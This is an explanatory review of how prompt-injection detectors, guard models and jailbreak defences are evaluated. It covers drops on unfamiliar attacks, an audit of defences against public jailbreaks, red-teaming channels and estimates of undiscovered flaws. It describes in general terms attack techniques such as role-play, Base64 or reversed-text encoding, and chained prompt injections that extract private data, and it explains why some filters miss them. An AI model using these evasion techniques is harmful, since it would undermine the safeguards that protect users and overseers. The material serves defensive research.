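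One explanation is that a detector can recognise the collection instead of the attack. Another classifier identified a prompt's source 96.6 per cent of the time, and eleven of the collections contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so knowing the source is enough to classify their prompts. However, Fomin is cautious about this explanation. Removing 14 features that seemed to depend on particular collections changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, and the gap was still 12.5 points in five collections with a real mixture of attacks and harmless prompts. Seven standard methods for reducing such gaps didn't close it either.

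The choice of test can also change which detector looks best. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) trained several detectors on three collections of prompts and tested them on others. They scored each detector by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives attacks and harmless prompts equal weight. DeBERTa, a language model trained as a classifier, scored 0.93 on new prompts from the training collections and about 0.75 on a combination of two unfamiliar ones. On another test, whose harmless prompts deliberately resembled attacks, a simple word-counting method did best, at about 0.81.

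The difference was larger when false alarms were limited to 5 per cent of harmless prompts. Under that limit, DeBERTa caught 94 per cent of attacks from familiar collections and 52 per cent from the unfamiliar pair. The 94 per cent figure is uncertain because each familiar test set had only 40 harmless prompts, so the limit allowed only two false alarms per set.

### A new kind of attack from the same author

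A detector can do worse on unfamiliar kinds of attack even when their author is the same. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) generated 5,441 prompts from templates and trained a detector on part of them. On a random split of the prompts, the detector classified every test prompt correctly. When Akhi kept three kinds of attack out of training, accuracy fell to 75.5 per cent, and the detector caught only about 18 per cent of attacks disguised by an encoding such as Base64 or reversed text. Akhi had designed both the training and test prompts, so the new kinds of attack were enough to cause the drop.

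The random split was also very easy, because 70 per cent of its test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt.

Adding 24 examples of the two main missing kinds raised accuracy on a related test from 66.7 to 96.5 per cent. Accuracy also improved on templates and encodings that weren't among the 24. But the detector had mostly learned to treat encoded text as an attack, which a test containing only attacks would not have revealed. On a separate set of prompts with new encodings, it caught 96 per cent of attacks, up from 23 per cent, but let through only 9 per cent of harmless encoded prompts, down from 92 per cent.

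Akhi also tested four detectors on a public collection of human-written prompts from deepset, a German software company. Deepset had trained its own detector on another part of that collection. That detector caught 98 per cent of the injections and flagged none of the harmless prompts, while the other three caught between 22 and 42 per cent of the injections. On Akhi's own prompts, however, deepset's detector flagged 332 of 418 harmless ones, so its results on deepset's collection were a poor guide to its performance on other prompts.

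However, at least one detector has done well on unfamiliar attacks. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes AdvGuard, which detects attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. The researchers left each of four attack families out of training in turn, and AdvGuard caught 99.98 per cent of the unfamiliar attacks on average, with no false alarms. All four families have the same goal, which probably makes a new one easier to recognise. The harmless prompts in training and testing also came from the same pool.

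### Guard models on newly written prompts

Several companies publish guard models, which are safety classifiers that anyone can download. Outsiders usually can't retrain these models with one collection left out, and may not know what was in the training data. But they can compare the models' results on public prompts with results on previously unseen prompts.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. The new prompts mostly placed a harmful aim in a plausible setting, such as academic research or a company security check. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0 per cent, but its accuracy fell to 33.8 per cent on the new ones. An IBM model had the smallest drop, 6.5 percentage points, but its accuracy on the public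 prompts was only 56.2 per cent.

Some of these drops at least partly reflect a change in the mix of prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless conversations, compared with only ten of the new prompts. A guard model that lets nearly everything through gets those 500 right but scores much lower on a set made up almost entirely of attacks. Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B, for example, fell from 51.1 to 24.8 per cent. Young's totals imply that it caught 21 or 22 per cent of the harmful public prompts and between 19 and 27 per cent of the harmful new ones, so it may have been no worse at detecting the new attacks.

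Qwen3Guard's drop is almost as large under the same calculation. It caught about 90 per cent of the harmful public prompts and between 29 and 36 per cent of the new ones. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) had reported an average score of 90.0 on public English benchmarks. That score is an F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, so it isn't directly comparable with Young's figures. The model also has a strict and a loose mode, and the report counted whichever did better on each benchmark, whereas a user has to choose a mode without knowing which attacks will come.

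Unfamiliar authorship is only one possible reason for the drop. The new prompts were also subtler than the public ones, and Young acknowledges writing attacks in styles that seemed likely to succeed. In one published example, someone claiming to be a supplier asks how to get access to a company's supplier database, a request another person might reasonably allow. Two labellers could agree closely on such prompts and still follow a stricter rule than the guard model's builders intended.

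### The August 2026 audit

Researchers had already broken many published defences with attacks tailored to them. In August, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested untailored attacks in *Breaking the Assumptions*. They took 100 jailbreak prompts, most from more than 40 public sources such as Reddit and GitHub, and added some of their own. They ran these against six defences that work on the user's input, protecting six open models.

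Most of the defences had been tested on attacks that a program generates, often by adding a string of odd characters to a request. The public prompts were fluent stories and role-plays. Before looking at the results, Pratap and colleagues wrote down what each defence assumed about attacks and predicted how it would fail if that assumption was wrong.

The clearest failure was a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Perplexity is higher for odd strings than for ordinary prose. The filter's perplexity check flagged none of 3,000 records. Its builders had said that it doesn't work on attacks written by people, but someone who knew only its results on machine-made strings would have expected it to do much better.

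With no defence, 13.3 per cent of single-message attacks succeeded on average. With each of the five defences tested on such attacks, the average was between 10.7 and 16.0 per cent. Four of the six models refused every prompt even without a defence, so the averages depend mostly on the other two, Microsoft's Phi-4 and IBM's Granite 4.1.

Small differences between the defences mean little. Attacks on Google's Gemma 4 succeeded 5 per cent of the time with the perplexity filter and never without a defence. The filter can only block prompts, so it can't have caused the increase, which was probably random variation between runs. SmoothLLM, which makes random changes to copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote on the answers, raised the success rate on Phi-4 from 24 to 38 per cent. This larger increase is harder to dismiss, and the auditors suggest that the garbled text weakened the model's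 own tendency to refuse. But it was the largest increase among 30 comparisons, and they didn't correct for making so many.

The sixth defence monitors a conversation and is meant to stop it before an attack spread over several messages succeeds. It flagged only 12.1 per cent of the 2,526 successful attacks, although its builders had reported a 93 per cent success rate on a benchmark. The published design doesn't specify how to combine evidence from successive messages to decide when to raise an alarm, so the auditors supplied that rule. The result therefore partly reflects their rule, and it can't show how much the builders had overestimated the original monitor.

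The audit supports a fairly modest conclusion about authorship. Attacks already in circulation could expose these defences, and the builders could have found the same prompts with a web search. Their tests had not included that kind of attack from any author.

### What a left-out collection can't show

Datasets don't correspond neatly to authors, since one collection may contain the work of thousands of people and two collections may share a template. Fomin had to merge two password games from the same company because they used identical instructions, and found that 10.5 per cent of prompts had exact duplicates in other collections. All the duplicates were harmless prompts, but because of them, leaving out a collection doesn't always remove all its prompts from training.

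Test collections differ in subject as well as authorship. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that one of Protect AI's detectors had a perfect F1 on a test that overlapped with public data and an F1 of zero on an unfamiliar set, and attributes the difference to memorisation. The zero probably has more to do with the subject of the unfamiliar set than with who wrote the prompts. The detector is meant to find prompt injections, but the set consists of harmful requests and harmless counterparts. Fomin found that the same detector caught 74 per cent of jailbreaks but no plain harmful requests.

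Collections of attacks also differ in how they label examples. A request to play a villain might count as a jailbreak in one collection and as harmless fiction in another. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for injection detectors, combines several collections and keeps each one's original labels. When a detector trained on some sources fails on another, it may have learned a different definition of an attack.

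A guard model scores too high on a public test if its training data contained that test. The drop in its score on new prompts then reflects memorisation of the public test as well as the unfamiliarity of the new prompts. Young could not establish how much of Qwen3Guard's drop came from this contamination.

Researchers could get much closer to a true split by author with existing data. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) contains 208,095 different attack prompts from a contest to hijack an email assistant, each with an anonymous code for the team that wrote it. *Tensor Trust* (2023), which draws on an online game in which players attack one another's prompts, identifies attackers in the same way. A researcher could train a detector on some of the LLMail teams, test it on the others, and compare the result with that from a random split of the same size. All the teams attacked the same kind of assistant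 under the same rules, so subject and labels would vary much less than they do between collections.

Teams also differ in their preferred techniques, and Akhi's results show that a new technique alone can defeat a detector. The LLMail organisers sorted successful attacks from the contest's second phase into 12 families, such as false claims of authority and forged summaries. If a detector still did worse on attacks from unfamiliar teams within a single family, differences in technique would be a much less likely explanation for the drop.

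## Which channels find new attacks

A detector can only learn from attacks it is given, so a developer worried about unfamiliar attacks has to decide who should look for them. Internal teams, contractors, government institutes, bug bounty hunters and competition entrants have all found attacks that work, but published test results seldom include how many of those attacks were new. The best direct comparison comes from web browsers, where outside bug hunters and internal teams reported different kinds of flaws. The evidence for AI systems is mostly single cases, too few to rank the five channels.

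### Four ways to measure novelty

An attack is new to a developer if it uses a technique that the developer has not already tested or trained its safeguard against. Outside researchers rarely know what the developer has tried, so they measure novelty indirectly.

They can compare an attack with a list of known techniques. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps two such lists: ATT&CK for attacks on computer systems in general, and ATLAS for attacks on AI. Whether the attack counts as new depends on how finely the list divides techniques. If one pupil gets an essay out of the homework tutor by posing as a teacher and another by posing as a school inspector, they have used one technique if the list has a single entry for role-play, but two if it has an entry for each role. A public list also can't show what a particular company has tested, so an attack that has been in ATLAS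 for years may still surprise a builder who never tried it.

Clustering, which Gray Swan used to find near-copies among its competition entries, groups attacks by meaning and needs no list. But the groups reflect subject and wording as well as technique, so the same trick may land in different clusters if one essay is about volcanoes and another is about Vikings. The analyst also chooses how similar two texts must be to count as one attack, and a stricter threshold produces more "new" attacks from the same material.

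A more practical test is whether the attack defeats a safeguard that its builders have already patched against every attack they know. The UK AI Security Institute's rounds of attack and repair with OpenAI came close to this. But a patch can be too narrow. If a filter blocks only one wording of an old attack, a paraphrase will get through and count as new.

Researchers can also compare what different groups find to judge how many flaws remain. If two groups keep finding the same flaws, there may be few left, but if their findings rarely overlap, there are probably many more.

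### Estimating what nobody has found

Biologists use this reasoning to count animals. They catch some, mark them, release them, and count how many marked ones are in the next catch. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) applies it to software inspection, where a defect that both inspectors find counts as a recapture.

Suppose an internal team finds 20 flaws in a safeguard and outsiders find 30, of which 6 are the same.

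| | Outsiders found it | Outsiders missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team found it | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Internal team missed it | 24 | 56 (estimated) | 80 (estimated) |
| Total | 30 | 70 (estimated) | 100 (estimated) |

The outsiders found 6 of the internal team's 20 flaws, or 30 per cent. If they found the same share of all the flaws, their 30 must be 30 per cent of the total:

estimated total = internal finds × outside finds ÷ shared finds = 20 × 30 ÷ 6 = 100

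The two groups have found 44 different flaws between them, so an estimated 56 remain unseen.

With so few shared flaws, the estimate is very rough. Three shared flaws instead of six would double it to 200, and twelve would halve it to 50. The statistician Douglas Chapman's correction for small samples adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end, which gives 21 × 31 ÷ 7 − 1 = 92. The 95 per cent margin of error runs from about 46 to 138. The company has already found 44 flaws, so it could not tell whether those were nearly all of them or only about a third. In simulations of two-person inspections, however, El-Emam and Laitenberger found Chapman's version better than the alternatives for deciding whether to inspect a document again.

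The simple formula assumes that the groups work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Red teamers who have read the same papers and use the same tools will try many of the same things first, so their findings will overlap more than those of independent groups would. The extra overlap will make the formula underestimate how many flaws remain.

For example, suppose the safeguard has 100 flaws, of which 40 are fairly obvious and 60 require an idea that neither group has had. The internal team finds half of the obvious flaws and the outsiders find three quarters of them, which again makes 20 and 30. On average they will share 15, so the estimate will be 20 × 30 ÷ 15 = 40. That is the right number of obvious flaws, but it leaves out the other 60 because the calculation uses only flaws that at least one group found. The company would think that 5 flaws remained when the real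 number was 65.

This seems to happen in practice. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* tested several versions of the method on real software inspections and found that they tended to underestimate the number of defects, especially with fewer than four inspectors.

The estimate can also be too high if the finders tend to search different places. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes an attempt to count citations with two searches, one for labels and one for names. Authors usually needed only a label or a name, so the searches rarely found the same citation, and the estimated total was too high. A developer would cause the same problem by telling outsiders to skip whatever its own staff had covered.

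Somebody also has to decide when two attacks exploit the same flaw. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) shows how much such matching can matter. It used overlapping logs to estimate how many of an AI agent's actions every log had missed. In one simulated setting, when the program matched actions by exact identification numbers, the 95 per cent range contained the true count 94.6 per cent of the time. When it matched them by what they did, this fell to 40.1 per cent, because it counted different actions with the same effect as one. The error was not visible in the output. Jailbreaks have no identification numbers, so matching them requires judgement.

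Theodoro mentions an earlier use of the method on LLM security audits. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly report each group's results separately, so outsiders can't count how many flaws more than one group found.

### Tactics from ordinary chatbot users

The largest comparison of jailbreak techniques used prompts from chatbot users who were outside all five channels and had not been asked to test anything. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang and colleagues (2024) searched two public collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, for prompts that had got harmful answers or seemed likely to.

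The researchers read about 200 of the prompts and listed 35 tactics, such as giving the model a character to play or surrounding a request with irrelevant instructions. GPT-4 then identified the tactics in the whole set, labelled each as one of the 35 or as potentially novel, and defined the novel ones. A program grouped these definitions by similarity. Grouping definitions instead of whole prompts was a good choice because it reduces the influence of each prompt's topic.

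The researchers analysed several existing collections in the same way. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

| Source | Kind | Prompts | Distinct tactics | Tactics per 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat | Ordinary users | 16,854 | 5,688 | 34 |
| DAN | Jailbreaks collected in the wild | 666 | 510 | 77 |
| TrustLLM | Jailbreak templates | 1,400 | 280 | 20 |
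| PAIR | Automated attack method | 400 | 162 | 41 |
| TAP | Automated attack method | 398 | 149 | 37 |
| PAP | Persuasion-based attack method | 398 | 118 | 30 |
| HH-RLHF | Safety training data | 500 | 66 | 13 |

Ordinary users had by far the most tactics, but their sample was 25 times as large as DAN's. Counting tactics per 100 prompts puts DAN well ahead, but this measure favors small samples because new tactics become scarcer as a sample grows. A fair comparison would take random samples of the same size from every source.

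DAN also consists of prompts that circulated outside laboratories, so it doesn't fit a simple contrast between real users and researchers. The counts suggest that jailbreaks from the wild were more varied than those from the attack methods of the time. They are weaker evidence about professional testers because, as Jiang and colleagues point out, the leading developers keep their safety training data private. OpenAI may have been familiar with a tactic that was missing from a list of 35.

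The counts also allow a rough overlap estimate, which the researchers did not make. They found 2,526 tactics in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 3,903 in WildChat, but only 5,688 in total, so about 741 appeared in both. The formula gives 2,526 × 3,903 ÷ 741, or about 13,300 tactics, more than half of them unseen. This could be too low because popular tactics are likely to appear in both collections, or too high because GPT-4 may have defined some tactics so oddly that they matched nothing else. Even so, users seem to try more tactics than those found in these nearly 17,000 prompts.

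### What Microsoft's internal team reports

Internal teams publish few of their attacks, but Microsoft has described how its team works. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations between 2021 and October 2024. For each attack, the team records who it was imitating, the technique it used, the weakness it exploited and the possible harm. It matches techniques to MITRE's lists where it can.

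Bullwinkel and colleagues don't say how many attacks fitted no entry, and their examples mostly reuse or combine known techniques. In one operation, a model that usually refused written requests often complied when the same kind of request appeared as text in an image. In another, the team found that a video-processing product used an outdated component with a well-known type of security flaw. A third operation chained several prompt injections to explore a product's internal functions and then extract private data. Each step was familiar, but the combination was specific to that product, and someone testing only the model would probably have missed it.

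Finding new attacks is not the team's main aim. It found that basic techniques often worked as well as attacks calculated from a model's internals, and it recommends trying them first because real attackers are more likely to use them. That advice is sensible while simple attacks still work against products. It also means a low count of new techniques would not show that an internal team was doing badly.

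Bullwinkel and colleagues emphasize finding new kinds of harm more. They connected a language model to speech software to see whether it could run a scam by voice, and studied how chatbots answer people in distress. A fixed benchmark can't find new kinds of harm, because someone has to define a harm before a benchmark can measure it. They argue that automated tools help broaden testing but that people still need to decide what to look for. That is plausible, though they have an obvious interest in the value of their own work and don't compare themselves with outsiders.

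Microsoft also separates attackers from builders to some extent, with a red team that finds problems and product teams that fix them. An employee who attacks a colleague's product may have had no part in designing it, so the two don't necessarily share assumptions just because they work for the same company.

### DEF CON and the ARIA pilot

In August 2024 the hacker convention DEF CON held its second public exercise in attacking language models. Entrants received OLMo, an open model protected by a safety classifier, and a model card describing what the model could do and how often it should refuse. The organisers wanted more than one-off jailbreaks, so entrants had to show that the model misbehaved in a way the card didn't cover, or more often than the card stated.

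One winner described the contest in an account for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The winner's first successful report used a conventional jailbreak that switched between languages and formats. The next day the organisers required entries in English, because the judges had trouble grading Japanese and Korean. That made judging more reliable but excluded attacks that use other languages from the rest of the contest.

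The entry that won the prize for best single submission used no jailbreak. The entrant asked OLMo to summarise laws that did not exist, and the model invented their contents. The organisers then added a warning to the model card that the model might accidentally give professional advice. The entry would have scored nothing for novelty against a list of attack techniques, but it exposed a class of uses for which the model was unsuitable.

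An organiser explained to the winner what the contest meant by a flaw, and a judge's comment prompted the winner to expand the entry from eight prompts to twenty. This help probably made the finding stronger, but it also shows how organisers can steer outsiders. One winner's account can't show how often the other entrants found something new.

The pilot of ARIA, a US government programme for assessing AI risks, had a broader intake. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) report in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that any adult living in the United States could apply, and that 457 people enrolled in autumn 2024. Kennedy and colleagues wanted to address the criticism that internal teams are not diverse enough and favour harm categories written by developers.

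But the ARIA programme set the scenarios. Entrants had to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel assistant produce errors or nonsensical plans, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers. A varied crowd might find many ways to do these things, but the format gave them little reason to report unlisted harms.

The 30 highest scorers then became eligible for a follow-up exercise at a security conference, where they attacked office software under six risk categories from a published list. Selecting people by score favours those who produce many successful attacks, but they may not have the most unusual ideas. The organisers could have reserved some places for entrants whose attacks were unlike anyone else's.

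Kennedy and colleagues also worked with Singapore's government on an exercise covering nine countries and their languages. Local participants may recognise a harmful stereotype that an English-speaking team would overlook. Microsoft's experience suggests that attack techniques may not change as much between languages. Its team found that a small model with safety training only in English resisted attacks surprisingly well in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, but did not establish whether this holds for languages with less training data. Kennedy and colleagues give no figures for how many attacks were new in any of their three exercises.

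### What browser bounties show

Browser makers have been paying outsiders to report security flaws for much longer, and their public records make it possible to compare channels. Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, found that over three years, bounties accounted for 28 per cent of the patched flaws in Chrome's security advisories and 24 per cent of those in Firefox's. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 flaws in Chrome, or roughly $1,160 each, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 in Firefox, or $3,000 each. Finifter and colleagues judged that the cost of both programmes compared well with that of hiring full-time researchers.

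Those figures show that outsiders contributed a lot, but not whether the companies' own staff would have found the same flaws anyway. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) looked at this more closely in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, using about 14 years of reports on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and about 10 years of reports on Firefox. The table uses their term "stable" for versions on general release.

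| | Chromium | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Valid reports from internal teams | 13,137 | 4,229 |
| Valid reports from outsiders | 12,221 | 1,837 |
| Share of internal reports on stable versions | 50.1% | 45.9% |
| Share of outside reports on stable versions | 78.9% | 57.8% |
| Flaws in stable versions that someone rediscovered | 8.6% | 9.3% |
| Flaws in development versions that someone rediscovered | 4.3% | 12.4% |

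In Chromium, internal teams most often reported programs reading or writing outside their allotted memory, while outsiders most often reported programs using memory they had already released. In Firefox, both groups reported the same type of flaw most often, but outsiders most often reported flaws in the code that handles web pages, and insiders in the code that speeds up JavaScript. The groups' reports also differed significantly in severity and programming language.

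With thousands of reports, even a small difference can be statistically significant. Some of the differences probably reflect where people looked, since insiders spent more of their effort on versions the public was not yet using. The internal reports also include flaws that automated tools found. But outsiders found many flaws of kinds that insiders reported less often, and for a company deciding whether to open a bounty, that result matters more than the reason for it.

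The low rediscovery rates are consistent with this, but they don't prove that the supply of flaws is enormous. Once a company patches a flaw, nobody else can find it in the new version, and browser makers fixed about a fifth of reported flaws within five days. Companies also typically pay only for the first report, so someone who suspects that a flaw is already known has little reason to write it up. Under Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, for example, reports from automated testing of code less than a week old are very unlikely to earn a reward, because Google's own tools have probably found the same bugs.

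The same habits would distort an overlap estimate for AI safeguards. If a developer fixes a jailbreak immediately and discards later reports of it, the record will show little overlap even if every tester tried the same attack. Developers could avoid this by having several groups attack the same frozen version and paying a small sum for duplicate reports that testers submit independently.

Outside researchers are also an imperfect substitute for real attackers. Atefi and colleagues identified 37 Chromium flaws and 18 Firefox flaws that attackers had exploited, and these differed in severity and affected versions from the flaws that bounty hunters reported. Outside researchers seldom reported flaws in the Firefox component that attackers exploited most. The samples are small, but these differences are a reason to check what a bounty rewards.

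Recruiting more people seems to help more than relying on a few good ones. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied 35 public bounty programmes on HackerOne, the platform Sharma and colleagues used to collect reports in Anthropic's first classifier bounty. The number of flaws found rose slightly faster than the number of researchers, and a programme with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many finds. Each researcher tended to find only a limited number of flaws in any one programme. The rate of discovery also fell over time and, according to their fitted curve, was about 40 per cent as high in the tenth week as in the first.

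Maillart and colleagues explain this by differences in skill and outlook. Each newcomer finds the flaws their approach reveals and then runs out of ideas. Maillart and colleagues therefore advise companies to keep recruiting new participants. The evidence is only a correlation, and large or badly written products may both contain more flaws and attract more researchers. Still, the finding raises doubts about bringing back the same AI red teamers, as OpenAI did with its biology experts, because they may have used up their best ideas.

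Lessons from browser security apply only partly to AI. A memory error usually has a definite location in the code, and a patch removes it. A jailbreak may be one of thousands of phrasings that exploit the same tendency in a model, so AI flaws are harder to count, and fixing one may leave similar ones open.

### Whether AI attackers have new ideas

Language models can write attacks much faster than people, but they have learned a great deal from human jailbreaks. WildTeaming's attack program is designed to recombine human tactics. It picks several at random from the list that Jiang and colleagues took from users' conversations, and a language model uses these tactics to rewrite a harmful request.

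This gave WildTeaming more variety than PAIR, an older program in which a language model improves its own attacks by trial and error. Against GPT-4, both eventually succeeded on about 80 per cent of requests. But when the researchers gave each program 30 tries and scored how reliably it could find up to five different attacks on the same request, WildTeaming scored 60 per cent and PAIR 45 per cent. The usual attack success rate does not show this difference, because a program that finds one attack and repeats it gets full marks.

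More recent work, such as *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), still builds attacks from tactics that people devised. The paper points out that WildTeaming combined these tactics at random, without learning from earlier successes. It reports that the WildTeaming dataset contains more than 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 tactics. Even with only one tactic per request, there are 650 million possible combinations, so a program could keep producing unseen attacks for a very long time without inventing a new tactic.

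Whether an attack that combines known techniques counts as new depends on the measure. A list of techniques would contain all its parts, but the combination might still get through a safeguard patched against each part separately. The developer has to fix it whether or not it counts as new. A new technique is more worrying because it may work in combination with thousands of old ones.

The 2026 successes of Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's automated attackers don't show whether such attackers find new kinds of attack, because they may have succeeded by trying known ideas more times. Gray Swan's automated attacker learned partly from people's competition entries, so some of its ideas came from those people.

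In a better test, researchers would settle on a list of known tactics before the attacks began, give human and AI attackers the same target and budget, and mix their successful attacks together. Judges who didn't know who had written each attack could then decide which ones matched none of the listed tactics. The judges would still disagree about borderline cases, but the researchers could report how often.

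### The channels compared

Rewards probably affect how many new attacks people find as much as the kind of people who take part does. A bounty that pays for the first report of each flaw encourages people to look where others have not. Gray Swan's prizes based on the number of successful attacks and OpenAI's single guaranteed prize for a universal jailbreak gave people less reason to do so.

The strongest individual cases among the AI tests come from government institutes. The UK institute found universal jailbreaks at OpenAI, and CAISI combined prompt injection with software flaws. Both institutes had unusual access and expertise, so these cases don't show that government testers are generally more inventive. But CAISI's result fits the browser evidence that people with different backgrounds find different flaws. So a developer with a fixed budget would probably learn more by adding a group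 with different training and its own tasks than by paying its current testers for more hours.

A dash in the table means that none of these studies and company documents provides evidence on the point.

| Channel | Access | Incentive | Who sets the tasks | Duplicates | Cost | Evidence of novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Usually the widest | Salary | The developer | Chrome's internal tools often find the same new bugs as outsiders | Salaries; amount – | Different flaws from outsiders in browsers; Microsoft gives examples but no count |
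| Contractor | What the developer supplies | Fee and possible repeat work | Usually the developer | – | – | Some working attacks on AI safeguards, but no measure of novelty |
| Government institute | By agreement, sometimes including filters' reasoning | Public duty | Often the institute, sometimes with the developer's questions | – | – | Strong single cases at OpenAI, but no count |
| Bug bounty | The product or a test interface | Payment for accepted reports | The developer | Typically unpaid; about 4 to 12% of browser flaws rediscovered | About $1,160 per Chrome flaw and $3,000 per Firefox flaw in the 2013 study | Different flaws from internal teams in browsers; for AI, – |
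| Public competition | A contest website or supplied software | Prizes and reputation | The organisers | Common in Gray Swan's contests | $171,800 in prizes for Gray Swan's 2025 contest | Much repetition; one unexpected kind of failure at DEF CON; for ARIA, – |

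## How much of the gap comes from authorship

Adding testers with different training may help a developer find new attacks, but it doesn't show how much to discount the figures developers have published. In some cases, outsiders' attacks had success rates more than 90 percentage points higher than those of the developers' attacks, while in others the developers' own attackers did better. Something besides the author differed in every comparison, so none isolates the effect of authorship. The comparison with the fewest other differences shows a gap of about five points, and even that could come from a difference in the test scenarios.

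### The paired results

A gap can have five causes. The outsiders may have put in more effort, which here includes skill and computing power as well as hours. They may have had better access, used a different definition of success, or adapted their attacks to the safeguard when the builders did not. The fifth cause is authorship itself, the difference that remains when builders and outsiders match on the other four.

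In the table, a cause is ruled out if it was much the same in both tests or should have pushed the results the other way.

| Safeguard | Builders' result | Outsiders' result | What else differed | Causes ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve language-model defences | Near zero for most | Above 90% for most | Effort, adaptation, some access | Definition of success |
| PIGuard | 28%, in a test co-written by two of its builders | 71% | Protected model, tasks, effort, access | Adaptation |
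| Progent | About 0.5–4.2% | 2.6% | Agent, strength of attack | No clear gap to explain |
| Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 | 4.4% of attack prompts | Four entrants answered every question, one with a universal jailbreak | Effort, adaptation, definition of success | Access |
| ChatGPT agent, biology | Filters caught 96.0% and 83.8% in two tests | Seven universal jailbreaks | Effort, adaptation, definition of success, version | Access |
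| Fable 5, private bounty | 5% of tasks | None in 2,000 submissions | Effort, access, length of tasks, unit of counting | Adaptation |
| Fable 5, UK institute | 5% of tasks | A jailbreak for single questions within hours | Effort, tasks, definition of success | Adaptation |
| GPT-6 Astra, jailbreaks | New jailbreaks found | None that met OpenAI's criteria | Effort, access, perhaps definition of success | Adaptation |
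| GPT-6 Astra, prompt injection | About 3.1% in 15 attempts | 8.5% in 15 attempts | Scenarios, source of attacks | Adaptation, access, number of attempts |

The largest gaps come from the twelve defences, but Nasr and colleagues also used more computing power than the builders.

Access is easier to rule out as a cause of the gap when the developers had at least as much of it as the outside attackers. This was true in Anthropic's public challenge and in the UK institute's test of OpenAI's safeguards.

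The strongest hint of an authorship effect is the prompt-injection result for GPT-6 Astra, where a gap of about five points remains after allowing for the number of attempts. The outsiders' attacks needed no special access and nobody had adapted them to Astra, so neither advantage explains the gap. If some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, the 3.1 per cent estimate for OpenAI's own attacker is too high and the gap is wider. OpenAI also uses that attacker in training, so shared attack data could plausibly explain the gap, but a harder set of scenarios could too.

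Gaps this large or larger also appear when the same side writes both sets of attacks. In CAISI's test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate rose by 70 points, although outsiders had written both sets. Success rates also rose when Google DeepMind and Gray Swan each strengthened their own attackers. Effort and adaptation can evidently produce a large gap by themselves.

### When authorship causes the other differences

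Authorship may also explain why effort or adaptation differed. Suppose the builders of the homework tutor attack it for a day, find nothing and stop. Outsiders who earn a prize for breaking it keep going for a week and succeed. Comparing only the first day of each test might show no difference between the groups. But the builders' published figure would still be misleading, because confidence in their own design led them to stop early.

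The right comparison therefore depends on the decision. Someone reading a developer's published figure needs to know the whole gap, including any part due to builders choosing easy attacks or stopping too soon. A developer deciding whom to pay for the next hundred hours of testing needs to know the difference at equal effort. If the whole gap were large but the difference at equal effort were zero, the remedy would be to make builders test harder.

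The definition of success raises the same problem. Willison objected to Anthropic's decision to make a single universal jailbreak the goal of its bounty. If builders tend to choose goals that their safeguard can keep attackers from reaching, then judging everyone by the builders' definition of success hides part of the effect of authorship.

### One standard attack on 49 image classifiers

Research on image classifiers offers a partial control. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* and ran it with fixed settings on 49 models from recent papers. The builders had reported each model's robust accuracy, the share of test images it still classified correctly after an attacker altered them within a set limit.

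AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are improved versions of the field's usual method, which changes an image step by step in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. The third searches for the smallest change that causes a mistake, and the fourth tries random changes and uses only the classifier's output scores. If any of the four succeeds, the image counts as broken.

Robust accuracy was lower than the builders had reported for 48 of the 49 models. It was more than 10 points lower for 13 of them, and more than 30 points lower for eight of those. But among the 46 models in the paper's main table, the median drop was only about 4 points. The mean was about 10 because 11 models accounted for three quarters of the total drop. Subtracting 10 points from every builder's claim would therefore have underestimated robust accuracy for most models and greatly overestimated it for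 a few.

The drops measure the quality of the builders' attacks better than they measure the effect of authorship. AutoAttack needs no tuning, so a builder who downloaded it would have got practically the same result as Croce and Hein. Most builders had also relied on the usual method, which other researchers had invented, or a weaker version of it, so in those cases one outsider's attack replaced a weaker one from another outsider.

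Greater effort and adaptation to each defence don't explain much of the drop either. AutoAttack used about as much computing power as the builders' tests had on average, and it made no adjustments for individual defences. It lowered the reported accuracy of every model but one. The builders of that model had run the usual attack from 180 different starting points, which took much more computing power, and reported an accuracy of 52.81 per cent, compared with 52.84 under AutoAttack.

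The usual attack can fail purely because of rounding. It uses the slope of the classifier's error to decide how to change an image. When a classifier is extremely confident, that slope can be so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving the attack with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published model by dividing its internal scores by a constant, which made the attack work much better without changing any of the model's decisions.

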